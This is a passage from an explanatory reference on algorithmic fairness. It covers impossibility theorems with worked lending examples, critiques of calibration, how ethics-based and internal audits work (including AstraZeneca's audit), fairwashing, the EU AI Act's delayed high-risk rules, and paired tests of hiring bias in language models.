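1. *p* × *N* of them would default. The model flags a share of these equal to its recall, so there are recall × *p* × *N* true positives.
2. For every correct flag there are (1 − precision) ÷ precision wrong ones. Multiplying this by the true positives gives the false positives.
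3. (1 − *p*) × *N* applicants would repay. Dividing the false positives by this number gives the false-positive rate, and *N* cancels out.

The result is:

false-positive rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × recall

If two groups have the same precision and the same recall but different base rates, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false-positive rate, unless every flag is correct.

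Suppose 40% of group A would default, compared with 20% of group B, and the bank's flag has a precision of 80% and a recall of 60% in both groups.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 400 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 240 | 120 |
| Flagged in total | 300 | 150 |
| Wrongly flagged | 60 | 30 |
| Would repay | 600 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 3.75% |

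The bank refuses creditworthy applicants from group A 2.7 times as often as those from group B. Yet it approves 70% of group A and 85% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.82, which satisfies the four-fifths rule.

The same formula accounts for most of the gap in false-positive rates in Broward County. If COMPAS had had the same precision and recall for white defendants as for Black defendants, the false-positive rate for white defendants would have been about 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants.

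The bank can equalise its false-positive rates if it accepts worse results on another measure. For example, it could flag fewer people in group A, which would bring that group's false-positive rate down to 3.75% and keep precision at 80%, but recall would fall from 60% to 22.5%. For every 1,000 applicants in group A, the bank would approve about 38 more creditworthy people and 150 more who go on to default, many of whom would lose their cars and damage their credit records. In a talk abstract titled *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Sharad Goel warns that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it should protect. For COMPAS, Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false-positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, with equal precision, would raise the false-negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to around 70%.

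Chouldechova thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let precision differ between groups, and found that even small differences allow a wide range of error rates. A lender or employer can do this by setting a different cut-off for each group, but in the US, setting cut-offs by race invites a claim of disparate treatment.

### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores, before anyone sets a cut-off. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated in the strict sense in each group, future defaulters have the same average score in both groups, and people who will repay have the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

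A few lines of algebra show why. Let *a* be the average score of defaulters and *b* the average score of repayers, each the same in both groups. When a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so:

*p* = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*, or *p* × (1 − *a*) = (1 − *p*) × *b*

If *a* is less than 1, then *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) equals *b* ÷ (1 − *a*). This ratio is the same for both groups, so their base rates are equal. If *a* is 1, then *b* must be 0, so every defaulter scores 100% and every repayer scores 0%.

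When base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions, for instance by being the same for everyone, but it does not necessarily do so. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come very close to meeting all three only when the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

Equal selection rates conflict with the other measures too. The share of a group that the bank flags is *p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate. If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, these shares can match only when recall equals the false-positive rate, which makes the flag no better than chance. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration.

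### What follows from the theorems

These results hold however an organisation produces its scores, so they would still apply if the bank went back to using loan officers. When base rates differ, the bank has to choose which measure to satisfy. Kleinberg and colleagues say they do not recommend how to make that choice.

The theorems would show that fairness is impossible only if fairness required meeting all the conflicting measures at once, which is a moral claim that no theorem can establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* quotes Green and Hu, who argue that calling a conflict between statistical measures an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory".

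The size of the conflict depends on how good the model is, so a vendor cannot use the theorems to excuse every disparity. If the loan flag had a precision of 95% and a recall of 90%, the two groups' false-positive rates would be 3.2% and 1.2%, and the gap would shrink from about six percentage points to two.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026) proved a general version of this in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, for scores that are calibrated over the whole population. A weighted sum of the differences in calibration and in average scores between two groups equals the model's mean squared error multiplied by a number that reflects how unevenly the groups divide between defaulters and repayers. If the bank halves its mean squared error, it halves that sum. If it adjusts the model without changing this error, it only moves unfairness from one measure to another. Differences in opposite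 directions cancel out, however, so a small sum can hide large violations. Elzayn and Goldin also cite Bell and colleagues (2023), who found that a model can nearly satisfy several measures in practice if small violations are acceptable.

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if the data differ at all between groups, a model that satisfies every fairness measure on a finite list still violates some other measure. A checklist therefore cannot certify a model as fair, however many measures it includes. But the paper's definition of a measure is very broad and includes comparisons that nobody would care about, so the proof does not show that the remaining violation matters.

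### Hedden's coins

One way out of the conflict is to deny that fairness requires most of these measures, as the philosopher Brian Hedden does in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021).

In his example, each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. An algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. Suppose room A has 12 coins with a 75% chance of heads and eight with a 12.5% chance, while room B has ten at 60% and ten at 40%. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest, the results are:

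| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

Hedden describes an algorithm that predicts coin flips in two rooms from each coin's known chance of heads. No algorithm could predict better, and the room has no influence on any prediction, so Hedden concludes that the algorithm is perfectly fair. Yet it violates ten of the eleven fairness measures he considers, even though heads are equally common in both rooms. The results on those measures differ between the rooms because room A has more clear-cut cases, meaning coins whose chance of heads is further from 50%. The algorithm satisfies only calibration, because a coin with a 60% chance of heads has that chance in either room.

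Hedden infers that none of the other ten measures is necessary for fairness, although violating one may still be evidence that something is wrong. He also distinguishes fair predictions from just results. If a fair model has bad effects on a disadvantaged group, the best remedy may be a different cut-off or a change in tax policy.

Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, accepts the logic of Hedden's argument but doubts that it applies to most machine learning. A coin's label describes that coin, whereas a credit model scores an applicant based on what other people did. The fairness measures Hedden rejects might still be necessary for predictions of that kind. Hedden says his argument extends to loans if each score matches the applicant's true chance of default, but no lender can know that it does.

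The example of the rooms also leaves out history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lazar and Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without unreasonably burdening others. The encyclopedia also describes evidentiary unfairness. Creditworthy people from poor neighbourhoods share many features with people who default, so they find it harder to show that they are a good risk. An unequal false-positive rate can reveal this problem, which a calibrated score can hide.

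Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, criticizes calibration on the grounds that everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose a bank scores some borrowers at an 18% risk of default, and the score is accurate on average for women and for men, but only 8% of those borrowers who moved house for work default. For a woman who moved for work, calibration by sex gives the bank no reason to prefer the 18% figure for women to the 8% figure for people who moved. Hu shows that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every group.

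A calibrated score can also be crude. Suppose a bank ignores income and gives everyone in a district the district's average default rate. If Black and white residents there default equally often, the score is calibrated by race in that district. The bank could still refuse the whole district, including everyone who would have repaid.

Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, treats every such measure as possible evidence of fairness or unfairness, with a weight that depends on the system and its setting. On this view, calibration by group is often weak evidence, because ordinary machine learning tends to produce it by default. This seems the most useful position for an auditor, who can accept Hedden's point that a disparity does not prove unfairness without dismissing disparities that call for an explanation.

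### Where the base rates come from

All these calculations treat the base rate as a group's true rate, but an auditor sees only the recorded rate. ProPublica counted arrests, and many people who commit crimes are never arrested. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders of one race more often than offenders of another, some of the gap between the recorded rates of 51% and 39% is due to policing.

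A model trained on biased records can pass a fairness test if the auditor checks it against the same records. Suppose 10% of benefit claimants in each of two districts misreport their income. Inspectors catch 80% of them in the district they visit often and 40% in the other, so the recorded rates are 8% and 4%. A model trained on these records will, on average, score people in the first district twice as high. An auditor who tests calibration against the records will find nothing wrong. To detect the bias, the agency would need to investigate a random sample of claimants in each district, equally thoroughly.

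In other cases the records are accurate but reflect past injustice. A family with savings can keep up its loan repayments through a month without work. If earlier discrimination left Black families with less wealth, more of them may default, and better records will not close the gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Hellman's view that a lender who acts on such data compounds the earlier injustice and so has a moral reason to act differently, although other reasons can outweigh it. On this view, a disparity can be unjustified even when the base rates that explain it are accurate.

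Base rates can also change in response to decisions. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the usual assumption that base rates are fixed and lets people's behaviour respond to the classifier. For example, a car loan may help a borrower reach a better job and so make her more likely to repay her next loan.

### Defending a choice of measure

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose a principle for assessing decisions based on predictions: people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects, whatever their race or sex. An auditor who applies it to the loan must first decide what justifies a refusal. If the justification is that the applicant would default, people who would repay should face equal false-positive rates. If it is the risk the bank could reasonably estimate from the evidence it had, people with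 the same estimated risk should have the same chance of a loan. The auditor would then check calibration and whether the bank applies one cut-off to everyone.

The answer also depends on what happens to people after they are flagged. A false positive that keeps a defendant in jail is a serious harm, but one that leads to an offer of support may be a benefit. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, and that researchers should instead study how automated decisions affect people's welfare. The bank can use precision, for instance, to calculate what share of its refusals were mistakes, but not how much those mistakes harmed the applicants.

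The law can narrow the choice of fairness measure. An auditor checking for disparate impact in hiring starts with selection rates, because the legal test is based on them, and may go on to look for a less discriminatory alternative. An ethics-based auditor has more freedom. She could truthfully report that the bank's flag is equally precise for both groups, that it satisfies the four-fifths rule, or that it rejects creditworthy applicants from group A 2.7 times as often as those from the other group. But if she bases her verdict on one of these figures, she has to give an ethical or legal reason for choosing it.

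## How an ethics or bias audit is carried out

After choosing and justifying a measure of fairness, an auditor still has most of the work to do. She must decide which systems to examine, obtain the data, find out how staff use the scores, and report to someone who can act on her findings. A bias audit may stop at comparing outcomes between groups, while an ethics-based audit usually covers more because it assesses systems against a set of principles.

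### The case for auditing

In a doctoral thesis on ethics-based auditing, Mökander (2023) traces the method's promise to three ideas: regular, transparent procedures improve governance; looking for problems during design can prevent harm; and an examiner independent of the people who built a system is more likely to judge it objectively.

If an auditor questions the bank's use of length of residence before the credit model goes live, the developers can easily try another feature. If she raises it two years later, the bank will already have refused many renters and built its lending targets around the model. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, cite an estimate that a software bug can cost up to 15 times more to fix in the testing phase than in the design phase.

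Proponents also expect audits to identify conduct that is lawful but objectionable, such as sending a refusal letter that names a factor without explaining the decision. An auditor bound by confidentiality can inspect a model that a bank would never publish, which gives outsiders some assurance while protecting the bank's trade secrets. The audit also leaves a record of who made each decision. Only experience can show whether audits deliver these expected benefits.

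### Ethics-based auditing

An ethics-based audit can examine the past or present behaviour of a person, an organisation or a system. Mökander and colleagues leave the choice of principles to the organisation, which should announce its choice and justify it in public. They combine three kinds of examination, which would ask different things of the bank:

- A functionality audit examines the reasons behind decisions. The auditor asks why the bank predicts missed payments rather than hardship, and who set the cut-off.
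- A code audit examines the program itself. It might reveal that the software treats a missing address history as zero years of residence.
- An impact audit examines the effects of the decisions, including how severe they are and how often they occur. The auditor finds out whom the bank refused and what happened to them.

Examining a system's policy, code or effects is a poor substitute for examining the other two, because code can carry out a bad policy perfectly and a sensible policy can have unforeseen effects.

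Mökander and colleagues call this kind of auditing "soft" yet "formal" because it has no legal force of its own but follows a fixed process. They think the auditor's main job is to get developers and managers to deliberate about ethics at points where they can still change the system, and to make sure the organisation has the documents to answer later inquiries.

Mökander and colleagues also set conditions for a successful audit. The auditor should examine the staff and procedures around the software, keep monitoring its effects after launch, and use the findings to inform its redesign. The organisation should record who is responsible for each decision, set proportionate sanctions for misconduct, and align its incentives with its principles. A bank that pays its developers only for lower default rates would not meet the condition on incentives. The auditor and client should work together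 and treat the audit as a conversation. Mökander and colleagues accept that few organisations will meet all these conditions at once.

That last condition can compromise the auditor's independence. If she helps the bank design its fairness test, she will find it awkward to report a year later that the test was poor. Mökander and colleagues recognise the risk that auditors will go easy on their clients, and suggest that when a system fails, both the auditor and the system's owner should lose their licences, which would require a licensing body.

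Audits have substantial limits. An audit can reveal a conflict between two values but cannot determine which should take priority. Weekly software updates can make last month's findings obsolete, and a system may behave differently in use than in a test environment. The cost is hardest for small companies to bear. An auditor who has no data on applicants' race cannot tell whether a lender's decisions have a disparate impact by race. Auditors also cannot do the work without either a willing client or the legal power to compel cooperation.

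### What happened at AstraZeneca

Over 12 months, Mökander and Floridi observed an audit at the drug company AstraZeneca by sitting in on meetings and interviewing 18 people.

In November 2020, AstraZeneca's board published five principles committing the company to AI that is private and secure; explainable and transparent; fair; accountable; and human-centric and socially beneficial. A year later the company hired a professional services firm, unnamed under a confidentiality agreement, to check how far the business had adopted them. The auditors reviewed the company's overall governance and then looked at selected projects in depth. They interviewed managers and developers and read sample documents, but they tested no models and reviewed no code or data. One employee complained that the discussion covered only basic assumptions and whether documents were complete, and didn't see what this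 had to do with AI.

AstraZeneca found it hard to decide which systems its principles covered. Internal audit staff feared that a narrow definition of AI would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add paperwork to methods they had used for years. One manager insisted that his department had no AI projects, only large-scale analytics. The company gave up on a precise definition and listed examples instead. The principles cover an automated test that sorts patients into the arms of a clinical trial, but not a statistical test that a researcher runs during data analysis.

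The examples helped staff classify their projects but did not produce a complete inventory of systems, so the auditors depended on the business to identify projects for close review. In lending or hiring this would be a serious weakness, because a bank that chooses which models its auditor reviews can leave out the one it is worried about.

The company's structure also caused problems because each business area ran its own AI governance and understood risk differently. Research staff tended to think of risks to patients, while commercial staff thought of financial and contractual risks. Although the company had spent more than six months drafting the principles and another year embedding them, parts of the company still did not know about the main compliance document when the auditors arrived.

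Systems bought from outside suppliers were even harder to audit. The auditors asked how developers had collected and cleaned the data behind each system, but neither they nor AstraZeneca could fully see what the suppliers had done. One participant had asked a partner for the data and did not get it. Mökander and Floridi warn that a company that applies its principles only to its own software gives its staff a reason to outsource risky projects. They recommend writing ethical criteria into purchasing procedures and contracts.

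The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, roughly a year's work for one person, even though it included no technical tests. About four full-time staff had also worked on AI governance during 2020 and 2021. A company with 76,000 employees can spare that much staff time more easily than a small lender can.

The prospect of an audit changed behaviour inside the company. Managers talked to their teams about the principles, and business areas developed procedures to have something to show. Several interviewees worried that preparing for the audit had started to take priority over its purpose. The researchers did not try to measure whether any system treated people better afterwards. Mökander and Floridi disclose that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate. This is a reason to be cautious about the favourable findings, but less so about the reported difficulties, which a sponsor would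 have little interest in publicising.

AstraZeneca's audit had an internal audience and no agreed measure of success, and other companies' audits appear to be similar. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024) draws on interviews with 34 people in the field across seven countries. It finds that ethics audits follow the stages of a financial audit but tend to lack strong involvement from affected people, measurement of success and external reporting.

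### An internal audit, stage by stage

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes an audit procedure that tests the system as well as the paperwork. The procedure is meant for an organisation's own audit team to use before launch, and all but one of the people who designed it worked at Google. Its five stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An artifact is any document or record that the process produces.

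Suppose a state agency has built a tool for renewing food benefits. (The example and its findings are invented.) The tool predicts whether each household still qualifies. It renews the clearest cases automatically and sends the others to a caseworker, marking some of them "probably ineligible". The agency has promised accuracy, equal treatment and human judgement in every decision to stop benefits.

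In the scoping stage, the auditors start from the project proposal and the agency's statement of principles, and hardly examine the software. They write an ethical review of whom the intended use is likely to affect and how. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part, because developers may not notice their own assumptions. A second document, the social impact assessment, covers the seriousness of each harm. The auditors rate a wrongful cut as severe and a wrongful renewal as moderate.

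**Mapping.** The auditors draw up a stakeholder map, which records who worked on the tool and in what role, and an overview of how its parts fit together. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists each way a design could fail, with its causes and consequences. They record their interviews in a field study report. In this case, they learn that caseworkers have six minutes for each file and almost always follow the mark on it, which casts doubt on the promise of human judgement before anyone has run a test.

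**Artifact collection.** The auditors use a design checklist to see whether the developers wrote the documents they should have. The two most important are the model card, which describes how the developers built the model, what it is for and how well it works for different groups, and the datasheet, which describes where the data came from. The agency's datasheet shows that its training records count a household as ineligible whenever its benefits stopped, even if the family had only missed a letter, so the tool has partly learned to predict missed paperwork. If a document is missing, the auditors can sometimes require the developers to write it, or write it themselves.

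**Testing.** The auditors use the failure analysis to decide what to test. They are concerned about seasonal workers, so they invent 500 pairs of households. Both households in a pair have the same yearly income, but one is paid evenly through the year and the other mostly in summer. The tool marks 9% of the evenly paid households and 27% of the seasonal ones as probably ineligible. The auditors record these as adversarial test results, meaning results from tests designed to make the system fail. They then fill in an ethical risk analysis chart, which combines the likelihood of each failure with its severity. The seasonal-income problem is both likely and severe, so they put it at the top.

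**Reflection.** Auditors and developers compare the results with the agency's principles and agree on a remediation plan. They decide to average income over 12 months, retrain the model on cases in which a caseworker confirmed the household's status, and give caseworkers more time. All the documents go into an algorithmic design history file, modelled on the files that medical device makers must keep. The agency's leaders then receive a summary report and can launch, delay or cancel the tool.

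The developers will want to know how small the gap between 9% and 27% has to become. Raji and colleagues anticipate this question. They note that safety engineers usually set a level of risk they will tolerate, and they think ethics could develop similar standards, but they do not supply one. The agency therefore has to return to the choice between measures of fairness.

Raji and colleagues also illustrate their procedure with invented projects, a smile-detecting photo booth and a tool that screens reports of child abuse. These examples show how the stages fit together, but not whether the procedure reduces harm. For evidence of that, they look to industries with long traditions of checking, such as commercial aviation, which has about one accident per two million flights. But airlines and aircraft makers also answer to regulators, and Raji and colleagues accept that internal audits are only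 one part of a wider system of checks.

### Who pays, who sets the norm and who sees the result

The agency's auditors can interview anyone and open any file, but they work for the agency, which limits their independence. AstraZeneca reduced this problem by hiring an outside firm, although the company still paid the firm and supplied the standard it was audited against. ProPublica didn't need permission to investigate the COMPAS score. It chose its own measure of fairness and published the result, but it had no access to the model.

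According to Galdón-Clavell, Lam and colleagues proposed an assurance audit in 2024 that emphasises organisational context and accountability. In assurance work generally, an auditor checks an organisation's claims against set criteria and gives an opinion that outsiders can rely on, as an accountant does with a company's annual accounts.

| Type of audit | Who pays | Who sets the norm | Who sees the result |
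|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | The organisation, as employer | Usually the organisation | Its leaders and developers |
| Commissioned | The organisation, as client | Usually the organisation | Its leaders, unless they publish it |
| Outsider | A newsroom, university or charity | The investigator | The public |
| Assurance | Usually the organisation, as client | A law or standard | Outsiders who rely on the opinion |

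An external norm makes it harder for the client to choose a flattering measure, but a checklist can miss problems its writers did not expect. Mökander and Floridi distinguish compliance assurance, in which auditors compare a system with existing rules, from risk assurance, in which they ask open questions about how it works. One of AstraZeneca's auditors said the richest information came from follow-up questions. A lender could use fixed criteria for the part of the audit that outsiders will rely on and open questions for the part that helps it improve.

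Some audits do not fit the table. Galdón-Clavell's audit in Barcelona was independent, used the public agency's own records and led to a published paper, but its funding terms confined it to bias and fairness. The audit did not quantitatively assess privacy and governance, which a preliminary review had also identified as possible risks.

### What different kinds of access reveal

An auditor with black-box access can submit cases and see the results, but not how the system reaches them. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's internal workings. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access alone is not enough for a rigorous audit. Galdón-Clavell reports that they also called for "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how an organisation developed and deployed the system.

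An auditor with black-box access to the benefits tool could find the gap between steady and seasonal earners by submitting pairs of households, but she could not tell what causes it. If she could open the model, she might find that it multiplies the latest month's income by 12, which overstates the yearly income of a fruit picker assessed in August. She would still have to talk to caseworkers to learn that they have six minutes for each file.

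The auditors in Barcelona had organisational access but not white-box access. They found that the recruitment platform lets an analyst filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency kept no record of who had used those filters. They could measure disparities in the shortlists but could not determine how much the platform, the analysts or the candidate pool had contributed to them.

Their records did let them examine individual hiring stages and job types. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. For full-time jobs, however, 9.00% of women and 11.87% of men reached the shortlist, an impact ratio of 0.758, which an auditor with only the overall hiring figures would have missed.

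More independent auditors tend to have less access. Raji and colleagues observe that outside auditors can often examine only a model's outputs, because companies protect the model and its training data as trade secrets, whereas internal auditors have access to almost everything. A process audit like AstraZeneca's is one compromise. It requires less confidential material than a code audit, so companies agree to it more readily, but Mökander and Floridi concede that it cannot support verifiable claims about how a self-learning system affects people over time.

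### How an audit can mislead

An auditor who depends on the audited company for her next contract has a reason to be lenient. Galdón-Clavell cites work by Costanza-Chock and colleagues (2022) on how auditors' institutional positions shape the scope and outcome of their audits. Even without corruption, a client can influence an audit by leaving a problematic system out of the contract, so that the auditor reports truthfully but only on the other systems.

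The usual remedy is accreditation, in which a public body would license auditors, set their methods and withdraw the licences of those who approve bad systems. Mökander and colleagues favour an independent body to oversee ethics-based audits, and standard reporting formats. The evidence for accreditation comes from other fields. Raji and colleagues cite international surveys of tax compliance, in which a fixed and vetted audit method was among the most effective ways to persuade companies to respect the results and pay in full. These surveys support using a standard method, but they are weaker evidence on whether a licensed auditor would stand up to a client who pays her. Accreditation also leaves that payment in place unless the public body chooses the auditor or collects the fee.

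Companies also have commercial reasons to advertise that they have passed an audit. AstraZeneca expected its principles to strengthen its brand as well as reduce its risks. In the 2023 thesis, Mökander warns that claims to have audited a system are hard to verify and may give people a false sense of security if there is no shared understanding of what an ethics-based audit involves. A job applicant told that an employer's software has passed an audit, for example, cannot tell whether anyone tested it.

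Mandatory disclosure would address this by requiring companies to publish what the auditor examined, which measure she used and what she found. Readers could then see that an audit like AstraZeneca's had included no technical tests. The finding that ethics audits are rarely reported to outsiders suggests that few companies will publish these details voluntarily. A legal duty may not be enough, since few of the employers that researchers checked under New York City's bias-audit law, Local Law 144, had posted a report.

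A company can also mislead with accurate data by choosing where the count begins. Say that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job. A fixed rule about gaps in employment removes 100 of the men and 300 of the women, and a predictive model then passes half of those who remain:

- Measured from the model onwards, 450 of 900 men and 350 of 700 women pass. Both rates are 50%, so the impact ratio is 1.
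- Measured from the first application, 45% of men and 35% of women pass, and the impact ratio is 0.78.

An auditor whose contract covers only the model will report perfect parity. She can find the disparity only if she has a complete log of applications, including those the first rule removed, and can choose where the audit starts.

Legal protection for outside auditors could make that kind of omission riskier. A company's terms of service may forbid the automated testing that a paired test requires, so researchers who run one can face a lawsuit. The law could protect good-faith testing and give vetted researchers access to records under confidentiality. Outside audits have a good record of finding things that companies had not announced. ProPublica's analysis restarted the debate over conflicting measures of fairness, and Raji and colleagues cite an audit of commercial face-analysis software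 that found large differences in error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. These audits are evidence that outsiders can be useful even with little access. They do not show how much more outsiders would find with better access, but the argument from Casper and colleagues gives reason to expect a good deal more.

### Fairwashing

An organisation can also show the auditor something other than the system it uses. "Fairwashing" means making an unfair system look fair, for example by explaining its decisions with a simpler model that imitates it closely but hides the worst disparities.

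A model that closely imitates the one a lender actually uses can still hide a large disparity from an auditor. Suppose the lender's real model approves 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 350 of 1,000 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.70. The lender shows the auditor a model that makes the same decisions except that it approves 50 more people from group B. This raises the ratio to 0.80, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. The two models agree on 1,950 of 2,000 applicants, or 97.5%, so the lender could truthfully describe the second as a highly accurate guide to the first.

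A lender could also program its system to recognise an auditor's test cases, perhaps because they arrive in bulk or include addresses that do not exist, and to treat them more generously than real applications. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them.

An auditor can detect whether a lender has given her a substitute for the model it actually used by running a random sample of past applications through the model she was given and comparing the results with the lender's recorded decisions. If the two models produce different decisions in 2.5% of cases, a sample of 100 files will include at least one mismatch about 92% of the time, and a sample of 200 will do so more than 99% of the time. This works only if the records are genuine and complete and the lender cannot steer her towards particular files.

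Cryptography offers a stronger check. The lender publishes a short digital fingerprint computed from the audited model's file, which would almost certainly change if the file were altered. For each later decision, the lender supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that the model with that fingerprint produced this result from this applicant's data, without revealing the model or the data. The applicant or a regulator can verify the proof without trusting the lender.

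The proof would establish mathematically which model ran, without relying on anyone's honesty, but not whether the audited model was fair, the applicant's data were correct, or a loan officer followed the score. In the benefits agency, every proof could be valid while caseworkers with six minutes for each file still stopped the wrong families' benefits. Generating proofs also takes much more computing than running the model, so the method suits a small credit-scoring model better than a large language model that rates CVs.

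Even an honest and complete audit describes a system at one moment, and its results can expire as the model or the applicants change.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these checks compulsory. It regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and the high-risk uses listed in Annex III include recruitment and other employment decisions, assessments of people's creditworthiness, and decisions about who is eligible for public benefits. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's mark-up of the amended text, shows that the Act applies to any provider that places AI systems on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider is roughly what this reference calls a vendor, so an American company that sells CV-screening software to a French employer has to comply.

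Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, which cover matters such as risk management and human oversight. For employment, credit and benefits, the provider mostly does this itself, with no outside auditor, even though it profits from the system. In the terms of the table above, this is an internal audit against an external norm. Public authorities can investigate and impose penalties afterwards. A 2021 estimate for the European Commission, cited by Mökander and Floridi, put the average cost of certifying a system under the proposed Act at €16,800 to €23,000, or about 10–14% of its development cost, though critics thought this too low.

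Some deployers, including public agencies and lenders that score borrowers, must also assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. The benefits agency would therefore have to consider the effects on seasonal workers, but a typical private employer that rejects them for jobs would have no equivalent duty. This assessment is closer to Raji and colleagues' scoping stage than to their testing stage because it considers the likely harms of an intended use.

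After launch, the provider must keep monitoring the system's performance. Galdón-Clavell points out that this is difficult in practice because the deployer holds much of the data that would reveal unfair hiring, such as who applied and who was shortlisted. In Barcelona, the vendor held the matching logic and the agency held the data on outcomes. An investigator needs both, so monitoring by either one alone would have been incomplete.

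None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) confirms that the rules for uses listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products follow on 2 August 2028.

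One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, but they missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. According to the European Parliament, by October 2026 they had published one, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, and were still working on the rest.

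The missing standards matter more to an auditor than the postponement. A provider assessing its own CV-screening tool needs to know which disparity is too large, as the benefits agency's developers did, and a standard on quality management is unlikely to specify this. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the 2026 changes are largely cosmetic and only delay them. Companies that agree with her may use the extra 16 months to lobby for weaker duties instead of preparing to meet the current ones.

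## Controlled experiments on models and their human reviewers

An auditor can test whether a name changes a model's decision without seeing inside the model, by submitting two applications that differ only in the name and comparing the answers. Researchers used this method, called a paired test or correspondence test, on human decision-makers for about fifty years before they tried it on language models.

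### How a paired test works

In the best-known early example, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Those with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black ones. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, according to Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. The gap is 1.6 points within the same employer and type of job, the figure used by Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

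Gao and colleagues repeated that experiment with 14 language models in place of the employers:

1. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States.
2. For each one they wrote four pairs of candidates, 24,024 usable pairs in all. Both candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one.
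3. They told the model to act as a hiring manager, showed it one candidate at a time, and asked for a "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.
4. They counted the pairs in which the two candidates got different answers.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap in callback rates is therefore:

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

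If race made no difference, the 1,396 split pairs should divide about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far they are from doing so:

(|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so it is not a plausible explanation here.

In a paired test, the tester gives both candidates the same record. The test can therefore distinguish a biased model from a difference between the groups of applicants, which an impact ratio cannot do.

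### Early results on hiring and mortgages

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used both methods on the same applicants in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. They obtained applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district through a public records request and analysed the 801 that included a résumé and a video interview. GPT-3.5 rated each applicant from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants passed at higher rates than white applicants when only a 5 counted as a pass, but at lower rates when a 4 was enough. The sample was too small to estimate the ratios precisely, and the groups with better ratings might have been better qualified.

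The researchers then made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes, by changing names, pronouns and similar details. They gave them to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted despite new wording, an instruction to follow EEOC guidelines, and a change of employer to a mostly white district in West Virginia.

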